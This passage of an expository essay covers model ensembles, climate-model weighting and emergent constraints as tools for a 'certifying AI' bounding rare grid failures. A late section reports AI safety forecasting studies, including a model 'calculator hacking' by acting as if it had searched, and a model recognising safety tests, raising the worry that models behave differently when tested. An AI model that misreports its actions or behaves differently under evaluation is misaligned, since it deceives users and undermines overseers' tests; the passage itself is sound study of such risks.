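$$0.05^2 + \rho \times 0.05 \times 0.95,$$

which is 1.7% at $\rho = 0.3$ and 3.9% at $\rho = 0.77$. In the last case, the second opinion removes only about a fifth of the wrong approvals. The result could be worse if another AI's search for plans favours the errors that the certifying AIs share.

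Shared errors also affect language models that check each other's work. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes. A certifying AI could similarly approve a world model written by another language model if both failed to account for linked transformer failures.

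An ensemble would probably be more useful if its members worked in different ways. A physical simulation, a statistical model of past failures and an engineer's list of hazards share fewer causes of failure than three language models do. Developers could estimate the correlation $\rho$ by planting known faults in test cases and recording which members miss the same ones. That estimate would be valid for faults like the planted ones, but $\rho$ could be higher for faults nobody has imagined.

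### Whether a narrow spread can lower a risk estimate

A wide spread is good evidence of error. If two models' predictions of a transformer's temperature differ by 10 °C, at least one is wrong by 5 °C or more. A certifying AI that had relied on one of them should widen its uncertainty, which will usually raise its estimate of a rare harm. A narrow spread doesn't limit how large the error can be, because two models that differ by 0.1 °C could both be wrong by 20 °C.

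Weather forecasters can learn from a narrow spread because they find out within days whether their models were right. After thousands of forecasts, they know how large the errors usually are when the models agree. A certifying AI could build the same kind of record for routine voltage changes, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Even with an ideal ensemble of 30 models, where reality is exchangeable with the models, there is a 1 in 31 chance that reality is worse than all of them. If no model reaches the danger level, the ensemble therefore supports a bound of only about 3%. Without further assumptions, developers would need about a million exchangeable models to support a bound of one in a million. They could get a lower figure from fewer models by assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution, but they couldn't use the ensemble to test that assumption at such low probabilities.

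Agreement among models can still remove a particular doubt. Suppose engineers raised their risk estimate because they were unsure how quickly a battery responds. If the risk stays the same in models that cover every plausible response time, they can reverse that increase. The models have to differ on whatever caused the doubt. Thirty models that all treat transformer failures as independent give no reason to lower the estimated chance that both transformers fail in the same heatwave.

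## Whether every model should count equally

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble requires deciding how much weight to give each model. For years climate scientists gave every model the same weight, a practice called model democracy. A certifying AI with several world models faces the same decision, and its estimate of the probability of a rare harm can depend almost entirely on the weight of a single model.

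### One model, one vote

Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, compares weighting climate models to judging the weather for a garden party. The host reads a newspaper forecast, asks the farmer next door and looks at the sky. The host knows from experience whom to trust, and a second newspaper adds little if both papers rely on the same weather model. Climate scientists lack that experience because they must wait decades to check a forecast for 2100. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, therefore relied largely on averages that counted every model equally.

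In *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* (2017), Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues argue that counting every model equally makes sense only if the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and scattered around reality, and if their range matches our uncertainty. Strictly speaking, none of these conditions holds. Some models simulate almost no Arctic sea ice in September today, and others simulate more in 2100 than satellites observe now.

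The best argument for counting every model equally is that nobody knows how to use a model's score on today's climate to measure how well it will predict the future. One reason, which Knutti discusses, is that modellers can match the past in different ways. Past warming is roughly a model's temperature response multiplied by net heating, which is the heating from greenhouse gases minus the cooling from aerosols (fine particles such as soot and sulphates). Suppose greenhouse heating has been 3 units. A model with 1 unit of aerosol cooling and a response of 0.5 °C per unit gives 1 °C of warming, and so does a model with 2 units of cooling and a response of 1 °C per unit. If greenhouse heating later doubles and the aerosols disappear, the first model gives 3 °C of warming and the second gives 6 °C.

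Trimming outliers is also risky. Each group submits its best model and nobody tries to build an extreme one, so the range of models may already be too narrow. Knutti warned that down-weighting extreme models favors similar ones, even when they are similar because they share errors. Knutti also thought scientists would agree more easily on removing a few very poor models, such as ones that fail to conserve mass, than on choosing the best.

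### The weighting rule

By 2017, Knutti and colleagues thought the case for weighting was strong enough for some questions. Their rule gives model $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1+\sum_{j\ne i} e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}},$$

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. $D_i$ is the model's distance from observations, and $S_{ij}$ is its distance from model $j$. The top of the fraction shrinks as a model moves away from the observations. The bottom is about 1 for a model with no close relatives and 2 for a model with one exact copy, so the two copies share a single vote.

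The user has to choose two scales, $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$. A large $\sigma_D$ makes performance almost irrelevant, while a small one puts nearly all the weight on a few models. The other scale, $\sigma_S$, sets how close two models must be to count as near-duplicates.

Suppose a certifying AI has three grid models. Models A and B share most of their code, treat transformer failures as independent, and put the probability of a joint failure on a hot day at 1 in 1,000,000. Model C lets heat cause both failures and puts the probability at 1 in 1,000, but its everyday forecasts are somewhat worse. A and B are each at distance 0.5 from the observations, and C is at 0.7. A and B are 0.1 apart, and each is 1.0 from C.

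With both scales set to 0.5, the top of the fraction is 0.37 for A and B and 0.14 for C. The bottom is 1.98 for A and B and 1.04 for C. After rescaling, A and B get 37% each and C gets 27%. Other choices of $\sigma_D$ give very different results:

| $\sigma_D$ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Weighted probability of joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 26% | 26% | 49% | 4.9 in 10,000 |
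| 0.5 | 37% | 37% | 27% | 2.7 in 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.2% | 3.4 in a million |

The top row shows the effect of correcting only for duplicates. A and B together hold about half the weight, compared with two thirds under equal votes. The estimated risk is about 145 times lower in the bottom row than in the top row, although the models and observations are the same.

The rule could unfairly reduce the weight of two independent models that resemble each other because both are close to the truth. Knutti and colleagues answer that, in their data, models are typically much further from the observations than duplicates are from each other. Their results also depended little on how strongly they penalised similarity.

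They tried the rule on September Arctic sea ice under a moderate-emissions scenario. They measured each model's distance from observations using four quantities combined: average ice extent from 1980 to 2013, the trend in that extent, monthly temperatures, and the year-to-year variation in those temperatures. The unweighted range for 2100 was too wide to support a conclusion. The weighted models pointed to nearly ice-free Septembers, with a 90% range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres. Weighting by any one of the four quantities gave a decline that was either similar to that in the unweighted models or faster.

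This is a favourable case, because the past should be informative for a physical reason. Melting ice exposes darker water, which absorbs more sunlight, and a model in which this effect is strong loses ice faster in both the past and the future. A model that starts without ice also can't show when the ice will disappear.

### Treating one model as the truth

To choose $\sigma_D$, Knutti and colleagues treated each model in turn as the truth and used the others to predict its future. Small values of $\sigma_D$, which give the sharpest weights, produced the best single predictions. But values below 0.37 made the weighted ranges overconfident, with the 90% range containing the "true" outcome less than about 90% of the time.

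The smallest acceptable $\sigma_D$ depended on which models were included. Near-duplicates make the test too easy, because each can be predicted very well from the other. With only one model per institution, the value rose to 0.57, which would widen the projected ranges by about 20%. Knutti and colleagues say there is no objective way to choose $\sigma_D$, and they advise researchers to publish unweighted results alongside weighted ones.

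A certifying AI could use this test to reject weights that make its ranges too narrow. Thirty models are enough to detect that a 90% range fails half the time, but far too few to check a bound of one in a million.

### The hot models of CMIP6

In CMIP5, the models' climate sensitivities ranged from 2.1 to 4.6 °C. Gavin Schmidt (2021), in *#NotAllModels*, notes that this happened to be close to the range scientists had assessed from other evidence, so weighting the models equally did little practical harm. But in CMIP6, 18% of the models had a sensitivity above 5 °C, and 27% exceeded the highest value in CMIP5, according to Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022).

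Schmidt points out that most of these "hot models" came from highly respected groups and reproduced today's climate very well. But many reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it. A large review of several kinds of evidence also counted against them, because it had narrowed the plausible range of sensitivity.

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report therefore replaced the raw average with "assessed warming". The report averaged three studies that had adjusted the projections to fit observed warming, then combined the result with an emulator, a very simple climate model, set to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. This lowered the projected warming between now and 2100 by 15% to 29%, depending on the scenario.

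The change was largest at the top of the range. For a high-emissions scenario called SSP3-7.0, *GCMagicc v1* (2026) lists these figures for warming late this century:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw CMIP6 models | 3.2 °C | 4.3 °C | 5.7 °C |
| Assessed warming | 2.8 °C | 3.6 °C | 4.6 °C |

The IPCC published assessed warming only as a global average, along with estimates of sea-level rise. Researchers who study local rainfall or heatwaves still need complete models, so the guest post suggests a simple screen based on the transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Keeping only models with a response between 1.4 and 2.2 °C reproduces the assessed warming and discards about 40% of the models. A similar screen on long-run sensitivity discards 60%.

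Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected to the original advice in *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*, a letter to *Nature*, which had published that advice. Later evidence supports them on local harm. Swaminathan, Schewe and colleagues (2024), in *Regional Impacts Poorly Constrained by Climate Sensitivity*, found that changes in the conditions that drive floods, droughts and wildfires were generally unrelated to a model's climate sensitivity. Choosing models by sensitivity alone could therefore discard those that project the worst droughts for a reason unrelated to drought.

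The paper that proposed the screen doesn't recommend deleting the hot models either. It puts the chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C at more than 5%, and it recommends using the screened models for likely outcomes and the hot ones for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. Both are necessary because equal weights imply an 18% chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C, while the screen implies almost none. To arrive at 5%, each hot model would need about a quarter of the weight of an ordinary one.

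### Revised weights in 2026

Weighting models still changes the projections. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) weighted 37 CMIP6 models by how well they matched global temperatures from 2016 to 2024. The largest weight was 11%, and seven models got almost no weight. The median projection for 2100 was 2.67 °C, compared with 2.39 °C using the IPCC's estimate of warming per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the range was narrower. Checks against temperatures outside the fitting period went well.

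The formula used by Jiang and colleagues makes a model's weight proportional to $\hat\sigma^{-n}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the typical size of its errors and $n$ is the number of observations. With nine years of data, doubling the errors divides the weight by 512. Grid operators collect data much faster. After 1,000 days, errors just 1% larger would divide a model's weight by about 21,000, even if it were the only model that included the dangerous mechanism. Jiang and colleagues also replace their weighted mixture with a single normal distribution, which is reasonable for a 90% range but could badly understate a remote tail.

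The evidence against the hot models has also become less clear. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) argues that natural variability held down warming between 1981 and 2014, a period earlier researchers had used to judge the models. Using newer temperatures and satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the planet, it puts the transient response at 1.9 to 2.6 °C. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) gives that paper's best estimate as 2.25 °C, just outside the screen that had seemed sensible four years earlier.

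*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) also uses temperatures up to 2024 but gives a lower estimate of 1.81 °C (90% range 1.28 to 2.33 °C). By that estimate, the hottest models look too hot. Gyuleva herself told Aris that the higher estimate needs confirmation from other sources. For now, the hot models seem less likely to be right than equal weighting would imply, but there is no longer a good case for giving them zero weight.

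The next generation of models may help. Modelling groups began their first CMIP7 runs in spring 2026 and expected initial results later in the year, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026). CMIP7 also has software that automatically checks each model as soon as its data appear. But *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) notes that such efforts compare simulations of the past with observations and don't turn the results into weights for projections.

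### Whether everyday performance justifies weights for catastrophe

For ordinary outcomes, a certifying AI can weight models by their past accuracy, much as a weather forecaster would. If model A has predicted the next day's demand better than model C for a year, model A should count for more in the next forecast, and operators will soon find out if the weights are wrong.

That record is weak evidence of how well a model predicts joint transformer failure unless the same part of the model produces both predictions. Knutti and colleagues recommend asking which models are adequate for predicting a particular quantity, instead of which model is best. For the grid, that means scoring the models on evidence about heat and failure. Maintenance records could then raise or lower model C's weight, however poor its demand forecasts are. The ice-age simulations provided this kind of evidence about the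 hot models, because they tested how strongly the models respond to a large change in climate.

Evidence of this kind justifies giving models unequal weights when estimating the probability of catastrophe, but seldom unequal enough to support a very small probability. For the weighted average in the example to fall to two in a million, C's weight would have to be about 1 in 1,000. A few years of failure records might show that C is less plausible than A, but rarely a thousand times less plausible.

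Knutti and colleagues argue that weighting models by irrelevant scores does limited damage, because random weights barely change an average over many models. This is true of average warming, where every model contributes a similar amount. But the estimated probability of a rare harm may come almost entirely from one model. If one model in 30 gives a harm a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the rest give practically zero, the estimate changes in direct proportion to the random weight that one model receives.

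Returning to equal votes doesn't solve this problem. If ten more groups each built an independent model without the heat mechanism, C's share of the vote would fall from 1 in 3 to 1 in 13, and the estimated risk would fall with it, even though the groups had learned nothing about transformers.

### Averages for best estimates and outliers for upper bounds

The advice on hot models suggests that a certifying AI would do better to use weighted averages for best estimates and keep low-weight models for upper bounds. In the grid example, the highest probability among the three models is 1 in 1,000 in every row of the table, so the bound doesn't depend on $\sigma_D$. The cautious rule of Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, could drop model C because of its demand forecasts.

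If every model counts equally, one bad model can block a safe action. Engineers therefore need a reason other than a low overall score to remove a model. They could remove one that violates conservation of energy, or one that predicts disaster through a mechanism that measurements contradict. For example, if thousands of transformers have run safely at 40 °C, engineers can remove a model in which a transformer overheats at that temperature. A model whose only flaw is poor demand forecasts should stay in the set used for the bound.

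Climate scientists have another way to limit the harm from outliers. They examine each model's projections at a given level of warming, such as 2 °C, rather than in 2100, and separately estimate how likely the world is to reach that level. They can then use a hot model's projections of drought at 2 °C without relying on it to estimate how soon the world will warm that much.

Grid engineers could divide a risk in the same way. Suppose weather records show that extreme heat occurs on at most 1 day in 1,000, and the most pessimistic model still in the set gives a 10% chance of joint failure on such a day. The risk of joint failure in extreme heat is then at most 1 in 10,000 per day, compared with 1 in 10 if the engineers applied the pessimistic figure to every day. They use the pessimistic model only for the part of the risk that nobody has observed. They would still need a separate bound for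 joint failures in milder weather, and the weather record must remain valid as the climate warms.

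## Using relations across models to constrain what cannot be observed

One well-chosen measurement might be a better guide to the future than a model's overall accuracy today, which may have little bearing on how accurate its forecast is. Climate scientists look for a present-day quantity $x$ that is correlated with a future quantity $y$ across models. They then measure $x$ in the real world and use the relation to estimate $y$. They call such a relation an emergent constraint because it emerges only from the whole ensemble of models.

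A certifying AI could look for such relations among its own world models. It can't observe the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened, but it can compute the catastrophe's probability in each model and search for a measurable quantity that varies with that probability across the models.

### Snow and the straight line

The best-known success concerns snow. Melting snow exposes darker ground, which adds to warming. Models disagree about how strong this feedback will be as the planet warms, but scientists can measure it each spring when snow melts. In 2006 Alex Hall and Xin Qu found a linear relation across models between the feedback in the yearly cycle and the long-term feedback, according to *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?* (Williamson and Sansom, 2019).

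The relation held in the next generations of models. Thackeray, in *Assessing prior emergent constraints on surface albedo feedback in CMIP6*, describes it as very robust there. A similar relation for sea ice also held, but was slightly weaker. The models disagree about the snow feedback as much as before, so the measurement remains useful for choosing between them.

Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, set out the standard calculation. Researchers compute $x_m$ and $y_m$ for each of $M$ models and fit the line $\hat y = a + bx$ that makes the squared misses as small as possible. The typical miss is $s$, where

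$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M-2}\sum_m (y_m - \hat y_m)^2.$$

They then insert the measured value $x_0$, which has its own error $\sigma_x$. If all the errors are normal, the variance of the prediction is about

$$s^2\left[1 + \frac{1}{M} + \frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum_m (x_m-\bar x)^2}\right] + b^2\sigma_x^2.$$

The 1 in the brackets allows for the real world lying as far from the line as a typical model does. The other two terms in the brackets allow for uncertainty about the line's position, which grows as the measurement moves away from the models' average $\bar x$. The final term accounts for measurement error, which contributes more when the line is steeper.

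In 2018 Peter Cox, Chris Huntingford and Mark Williamson used this method to estimate climate sensitivity from the year-to-year variation in global temperature. Williamson and Sansom's refit of their line is

$$\text{climate sensitivity} = 1.23 + 12.06\,x,$$

and the measured $x$ is 0.13, with an error of 0.016. The prediction is therefore 2.8 °C. The scatter around the line is 0.59 °C, while the measurement error adds only 12.06 × 0.016, or 0.19 °C. Together with the doubt about the line, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.64 °C and a 66% range of 2.8 ± 0.6 °C. The IPCC's range at the time was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, so the result seemed to remove more than half of the uncertainty.

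### The record on climate sensitivity

Few other constraints on climate sensitivity have held up as well as the one on snow. Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017), in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, examined 19 of them. They split each correlation into contributions from different physical processes and regions, then checked whether it came from the process its proposers had named. It did for four constraints. Six others were doubtful because the correlation either came mainly from an unexpected process or region, or changed with the choice of models. Another six had no testable explanation.

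Some of the 19 constraints were old enough to test on models their proposers had never seen. One linked climate sensitivity to the size of the seasonal temperature cycle. The correlation was +0.4 in an early ensemble, −0.36 in CMIP3 and +0.35 in CMIP5. Schlund and colleagues report that Caldwell and colleagues tested five constraints on new models and only one passed.

Chance explains part of this record. With 16 models, two unrelated quantities have a correlation stronger than 0.5, in either direction, about 1 time in 20. A researcher who tries 100 irrelevant measurements will find about five that look significant, and climate models produce far more than 100 quantities. Chance correlations are even more common when models share code, because the effective sample is then smaller than the number of models.

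Schlund and colleagues tested 11 constraints on CMIP6, which none of the proposers had used. Nine became statistically weaker, and the 66% ranges widened by 51% on average. Eight of the 11 had passed a conventional significance test in CMIP5, but only five did in CMIP6. That is still more than chance would produce. Four of the 11 show how varied the results were:

| Present-day quantity | Sensitivity from CMIP5 | Sensitivity from CMIP6 | Share of model differences explained |
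|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature variability | 3.0 ± 0.7 °C | 3.7 ± 1.1 °C | 31%, then 1% |
| Excess rainfall in the south-east Pacific | 3.9 ± 0.7 °C | 3.8 ± 1.1 °C | 33%, then under 1% |
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with southern mid-latitudes | 3.7 ± 0.6 °C | 4.2 ± 1.0 °C | 38%, then 18% |
| Seasonal response of low ocean clouds | 3.4 ± 0.7 °C | 3.8 ± 0.7 °C | 5%, then 62% |

The relation in the last row looked good when its proposers published it, almost disappeared when Schlund and colleagues added 11 more CMIP5 models, and became the strongest of all in CMIP6, two changes that nobody predicted.

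The cloud-cover relation dates from CMIP3 and has held in two newer generations of models, although Caldwell and colleagues think the reasoning behind it is dubious. Its latest estimate, 4.2 °C, is above the IPCC's current range of 2.5 to 4 °C. A relation can evidently hold across generations of models without giving the right answer for the Earth.

Schlund and colleagues suggest a physical reason for the general decline. In earlier ensembles, the models disagreed about climate sensitivity mainly because of low clouds in the subtropics, and most constraints measured something related to those clouds. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean also became an important source of disagreement, and measurements of subtropical clouds give little information about them.

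### How the temperature-variability constraint failed

The constraint from temperature variability is the most instructive failure, because it began with a theory instead of a search for correlations. The theory treats the planet as a single box with heat capacity $C$. Its temperature $T$, measured from the usual level, follows

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = Q(t) - \lambda T.$$

Here $Q$ is random heating and cooling by the weather, with standard deviation $\sigma_Q$, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the planet sheds extra heat for each degree of warming. If a doubling of carbon dioxide adds heating $F$, warming stops when $\lambda T = F$, so climate sensitivity is $F/\lambda$. A planet with a small $\lambda$ has a high climate sensitivity, and its random temperature swings are larger and take longer to fade.

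Cox and colleagues combined the size and persistence of those swings into one number,

$$\Psi = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{-\ln\alpha}},$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of yearly temperatures and $\alpha$ is the correlation between one year and the next. In the one-box model, $\sigma_T^2 = \sigma_Q^2/(2\lambda C)$ and $-\ln\alpha = \lambda/C$. The heat capacity cancels, which leaves

$$\text{climate sensitivity} = \frac{F}{\lambda} = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{F}{\sigma_Q}\;\Psi.$$

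If $F$ and $\sigma_Q$ are about the same in every model, sensitivity is proportional to $\Psi$, which we can calculate from a temperature record. Across the 16 CMIP5 models that Cox and colleagues used, the correlation between $\Psi$ and sensitivity was 0.77.

Other researchers soon objected that the method didn't fully remove the effects of greenhouse gases and volcanoes from the record. Cox and colleagues agreed but argued that the remaining effects would help, since more sensitive models respond more strongly to the same heating.

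Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, found a correlation of 0.66 in a slightly different set of CMIP5 models but only 0.31 in CMIP6. They checked each assumption and found that $\sigma_Q$ was no longer independent of climate sensitivity. The correlation between the two was −0.09 in CMIP5 and −0.58 in CMIP6, so the more sensitive of the new models tended to have weaker random heating. By the formula, a model with twice the sensitivity and half the random heating of another has the same $\Psi$, so we can't distinguish the two models by measuring $\Psi$.

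Dividing $\Psi$ by $\sigma_Q$ restored a strong relation in both generations, so the theory remained viable. But the relation can't yet be used as a constraint because nobody can measure the Earth's $\sigma_Q$ accurately enough. Williamson and colleagues don't know why the new correlation appeared. An auditor checking the assumption in 2018 would have found it true of every ensemble then in use.

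The original correlation was also less certain than it looked. Williamson and colleagues recalculated the CMIP5 correlation 1,000 times, each time picking one of each model's repeated runs at random, and got values from 0.14 to 0.82.

### Why reality may lie off the models' line

Even a relation that holds in every generation of models may not hold for the Earth. Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021) argue in *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints* that a tight relation can come from a simplification all the models share.

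Suppose 20 grid models use the same formula for transformer cooling and differ only in one coefficient $k$. The transformer runs $20/k$ degrees hotter than the air on a normal day and $60/k$ degrees hotter under heavy overload. The overload rise is three times the normal rise in every model, so the two are perfectly correlated, but only because the models are so alike. If engineers measure a rise of 25 °C on a normal day, the constraint predicts a rise of 75 °C under overload, with no scatter. But if the real cooling fans cut out in extreme heat, and no model allows for that, the true rise could be 100 °C.

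Sanderson and colleagues cite a 2005 case in which researchers found a relation of this kind across a very large set of variants of a single climate model. The set was big enough to rule out chance, but the relation failed to predict the sensitivities of models with other structures.

Some constraints depend less on model structure than others. A relation that extends a trend, such as one between past and future warming, can be right even if the models get the causes of the trend partly wrong, whereas one that depends on a particular kind of cloud is only as reliable as the models' account of that cloud. Inferring the response to carbon dioxide from the response to random weather works only if the same processes control both. Constraints based on trends can still give conflicting results, as the 2026 estimates of the transient climate response did.

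Williamson and Sansom put the objection into the calculation. The standard method assumes that reality scatters around the line just as the models do. They let reality have a line of its own, centred on the models' line but with a different slope, intercept and scatter. The user decides how different it may be by stating a level of confidence that the relation holds in the real world. A confidence of 90%, for example, leaves a 5% chance that the true slope is zero or has the opposite sign. For temperature variability, the ranges for climate sensitivity are as follows:

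| Confidence in the relation | 66% range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.19 to 3.43 °C | 1.23 to 4.36 °C |
| 90% | 2.09 to 3.53 °C | 0.91 to 4.70 °C |
| 66% | 1.81 to 3.79 °C | 0.20 to 5.35 °C |
| 50% | 1.56 to 4.05 °C | −0.45 to 5.97 °C |

Doubt about the relation has a modest effect on the middle of the distribution and a larger one on its tails. Lowering confidence in it from 99% to 66% raises the top of the 66% range by about 0.4 °C and the top of the 95% range by 1.0 °C. Because a risk bound depends on the tail, this doubt affects it more than it affects a best estimate.

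The best estimate stays on the line fitted to the models whatever confidence the user states, so the method can't correct for an error that pushes every model in the same direction. Williamson and Sansom also advise against using it for relations found by trawling through model output, because no physical argument then supports any level of confidence.

### Blind tests of constrained projections

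Researchers can also run blind tests in which one model stands in for reality. O'Reilly, Brunner and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing observational constraints on future European climate in an out-of-sample framework*, took 125 CMIP6 simulations, removed the models' names and withheld everything after 2014. Five groups then treated the remaining data from each simulation as observations and used them to adjust projections from older models, with methods such as weighting the models or rescaling their responses.

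The adjustments generally made summer temperature projections for 2041–2060 more accurate, but they did not improve the rainfall projections. The summer temperature ranges were mostly too narrow both before and after adjustment. One method made the Mediterranean projections worse. An equal mixture of all five methods performed about as well as the best single one. These tests were harder than usual ones, in which the hidden model comes from the same ensemble as the rest, but they still weren't fully independent because many CMIP6 models descend from CMIP5 models.

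A constraint can also still hold but no longer be useful. Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Constraints on the Large-Scale Atmospheric Circulation and Regional Hydroclimate*, retested three relations in the CMIP6 climate models. The relation between the latitude of the southern jet stream and its future shift still narrowed the projections. The relation between large atmospheric waves and future winds over North America also held, but the newer models simulated the waves so much better that measuring them ruled out very little. The third relation, on California rainfall, did not appear robust.

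### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

AI developers also need to predict what they can't yet observe, and they have begun to publish their prediction errors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, contains the closest match to an emergent constraint. For each of nine kinds of forbidden content, the researchers fitted a line across earlier GPT-5 models, relating a model's score on difficult test prompts to the rate of that content in real use. They then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate from its test score.

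This was only a baseline, and a more direct method beat it in six of the nine categories. In that method, OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Automatic graders then count the misbehaviour. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate that users later encountered.

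The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had copied the real environment perfectly. So the main source of error was structural, as it was for the climate constraints, but the developers found this one within months because they could count the real cases.

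On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. But they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, and developers most need to foresee these large changes.

Ordinary safety tests are also weaker predictors because a model can recognise them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary test transcripts and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the relation between test scores and real behaviour can change from one model to the next, much as $\sigma_Q$ changed between generations of climate models.

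Simulated deployment also can't reliably detect very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict such failures by extrapolating from smaller tests. It estimates the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, even when that probability is tiny, and then studies how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows.

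Their method assumes that the logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 succeeds with probability $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the method predicts that each further tenfold increase in queries will shrink it by a third of its remaining size. The worst of 10,000 queries should then succeed about 1 time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 time in 60.

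For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst, was too low 72% of the time. The difference was even larger when predicting how often a query would cross a set danger level: the average error was about sixfold or sevenfold with the ten worst queries and between 2,000-fold and 11,000-fold with the standard curve. The normal model of the heavy-tailed quantity on the grid failed in the same way.

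Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their "deployment" queries from the same source, and the deployment set was at most about 1,000 times larger than the test set. Their forecasts therefore allow for a change in the number of queries but not in the kind of query, and the researchers acknowledge that real attackers adapt.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events in stages. For example, they find the prompts that give the most extreme 10% of answers, generate similar prompts, take the most extreme 10% of those, and continue. Three stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. About 200 trials were enough for some estimates. They applied this method to excessively long or repetitive answers. But the estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and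 Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

Developers also use small models to predict how large ones will perform, which resembles a constraint across an ensemble. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls the practice ubiquitous but not always reliable, because on some tests models score no better than chance until they are very large. If all the small models score at chance, their results show no trend to extrapolate.

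### What a certifying AI could take from this

Emergent constraints seem partly transferable. They suit behaviour that is common enough to count later, because developers can then learn how large the constraints' errors usually are. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the relation is known only from models, and experience in climate science shows how easily such relations change.

That record suggests some conditions for using such a relation. The most important is knowing the mechanism and checking, as Caldwell and colleagues did, that it actually produces the correlation. Suppose the two transformers fail together only because heat affects both, and that on any given day their failures are otherwise independent. If $p$ is each transformer's chance of failing on a given day, the chance that both fail is the average of $p^2$ across days, which engineers can estimate from records of single failures.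 If $p$ is 10% on the hottest 1% of days and practically zero on the rest, each transformer fails on 1 day in 1,000, but both fail on 1 day in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate they would have if their failures were fully independent, and the engineers can calculate it before both transformers ever fail together. A shared faulty relay would break the relation, so they would have to look for one separately.

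The relation should also hold in a new generation of models, preferably built by a team that didn't know about it. For a certifying AI, retraining the same language model to write more grid models would be a weak test, since the new models would probably leave out the same things as the old ones. Models with extra mechanisms would test the relation better. Until someone has run such a test, it would be prudent to widen the predicted range by at least the 51% that Schlund and colleagues found.

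A risk bound also needs an allowance for error, which can be much larger than the forecast itself. Suppose a constraint puts the probability of a harm at one in a million, and that errors in such forecasts are lognormal with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The upper bound with 95% confidence is then 44 in a million, and the average over the possible true values is about 14 in a million. These figures cover only the usual scatter. If there is also a 1% chance that the relation doesn't hold in the real world, and the harm would then have a probability of 1 in 1,000, this adds another 10 in a million by the equation of Ord and colleagues. Adding more models to the regression would locate the line more precisely, but it would not reduce the 1% chance that the relation doesn't hold.

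## Likelihood scales, confidence levels and expert judgement

The 1% chance that an emergent constraint fails in the real world was an assumption, because no regression can estimate it. Someone has to judge such numbers, and users need to know the basis for that judgement. IPCC reports express judgements in a fixed vocabulary that separates the probability of an outcome from the quality of the evidence for it.

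### The two IPCC scales

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tied seven phrases to ranges of probability:

| Phrase | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

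The other scale, confidence, has five levels from "very low" to "very high". Authors rate the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the level of agreement in the evidence and among experts (low, medium or high). Better evidence and closer agreement raise confidence, but no formula converts these two ratings into a confidence level, and Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to treat confidence as a probability.

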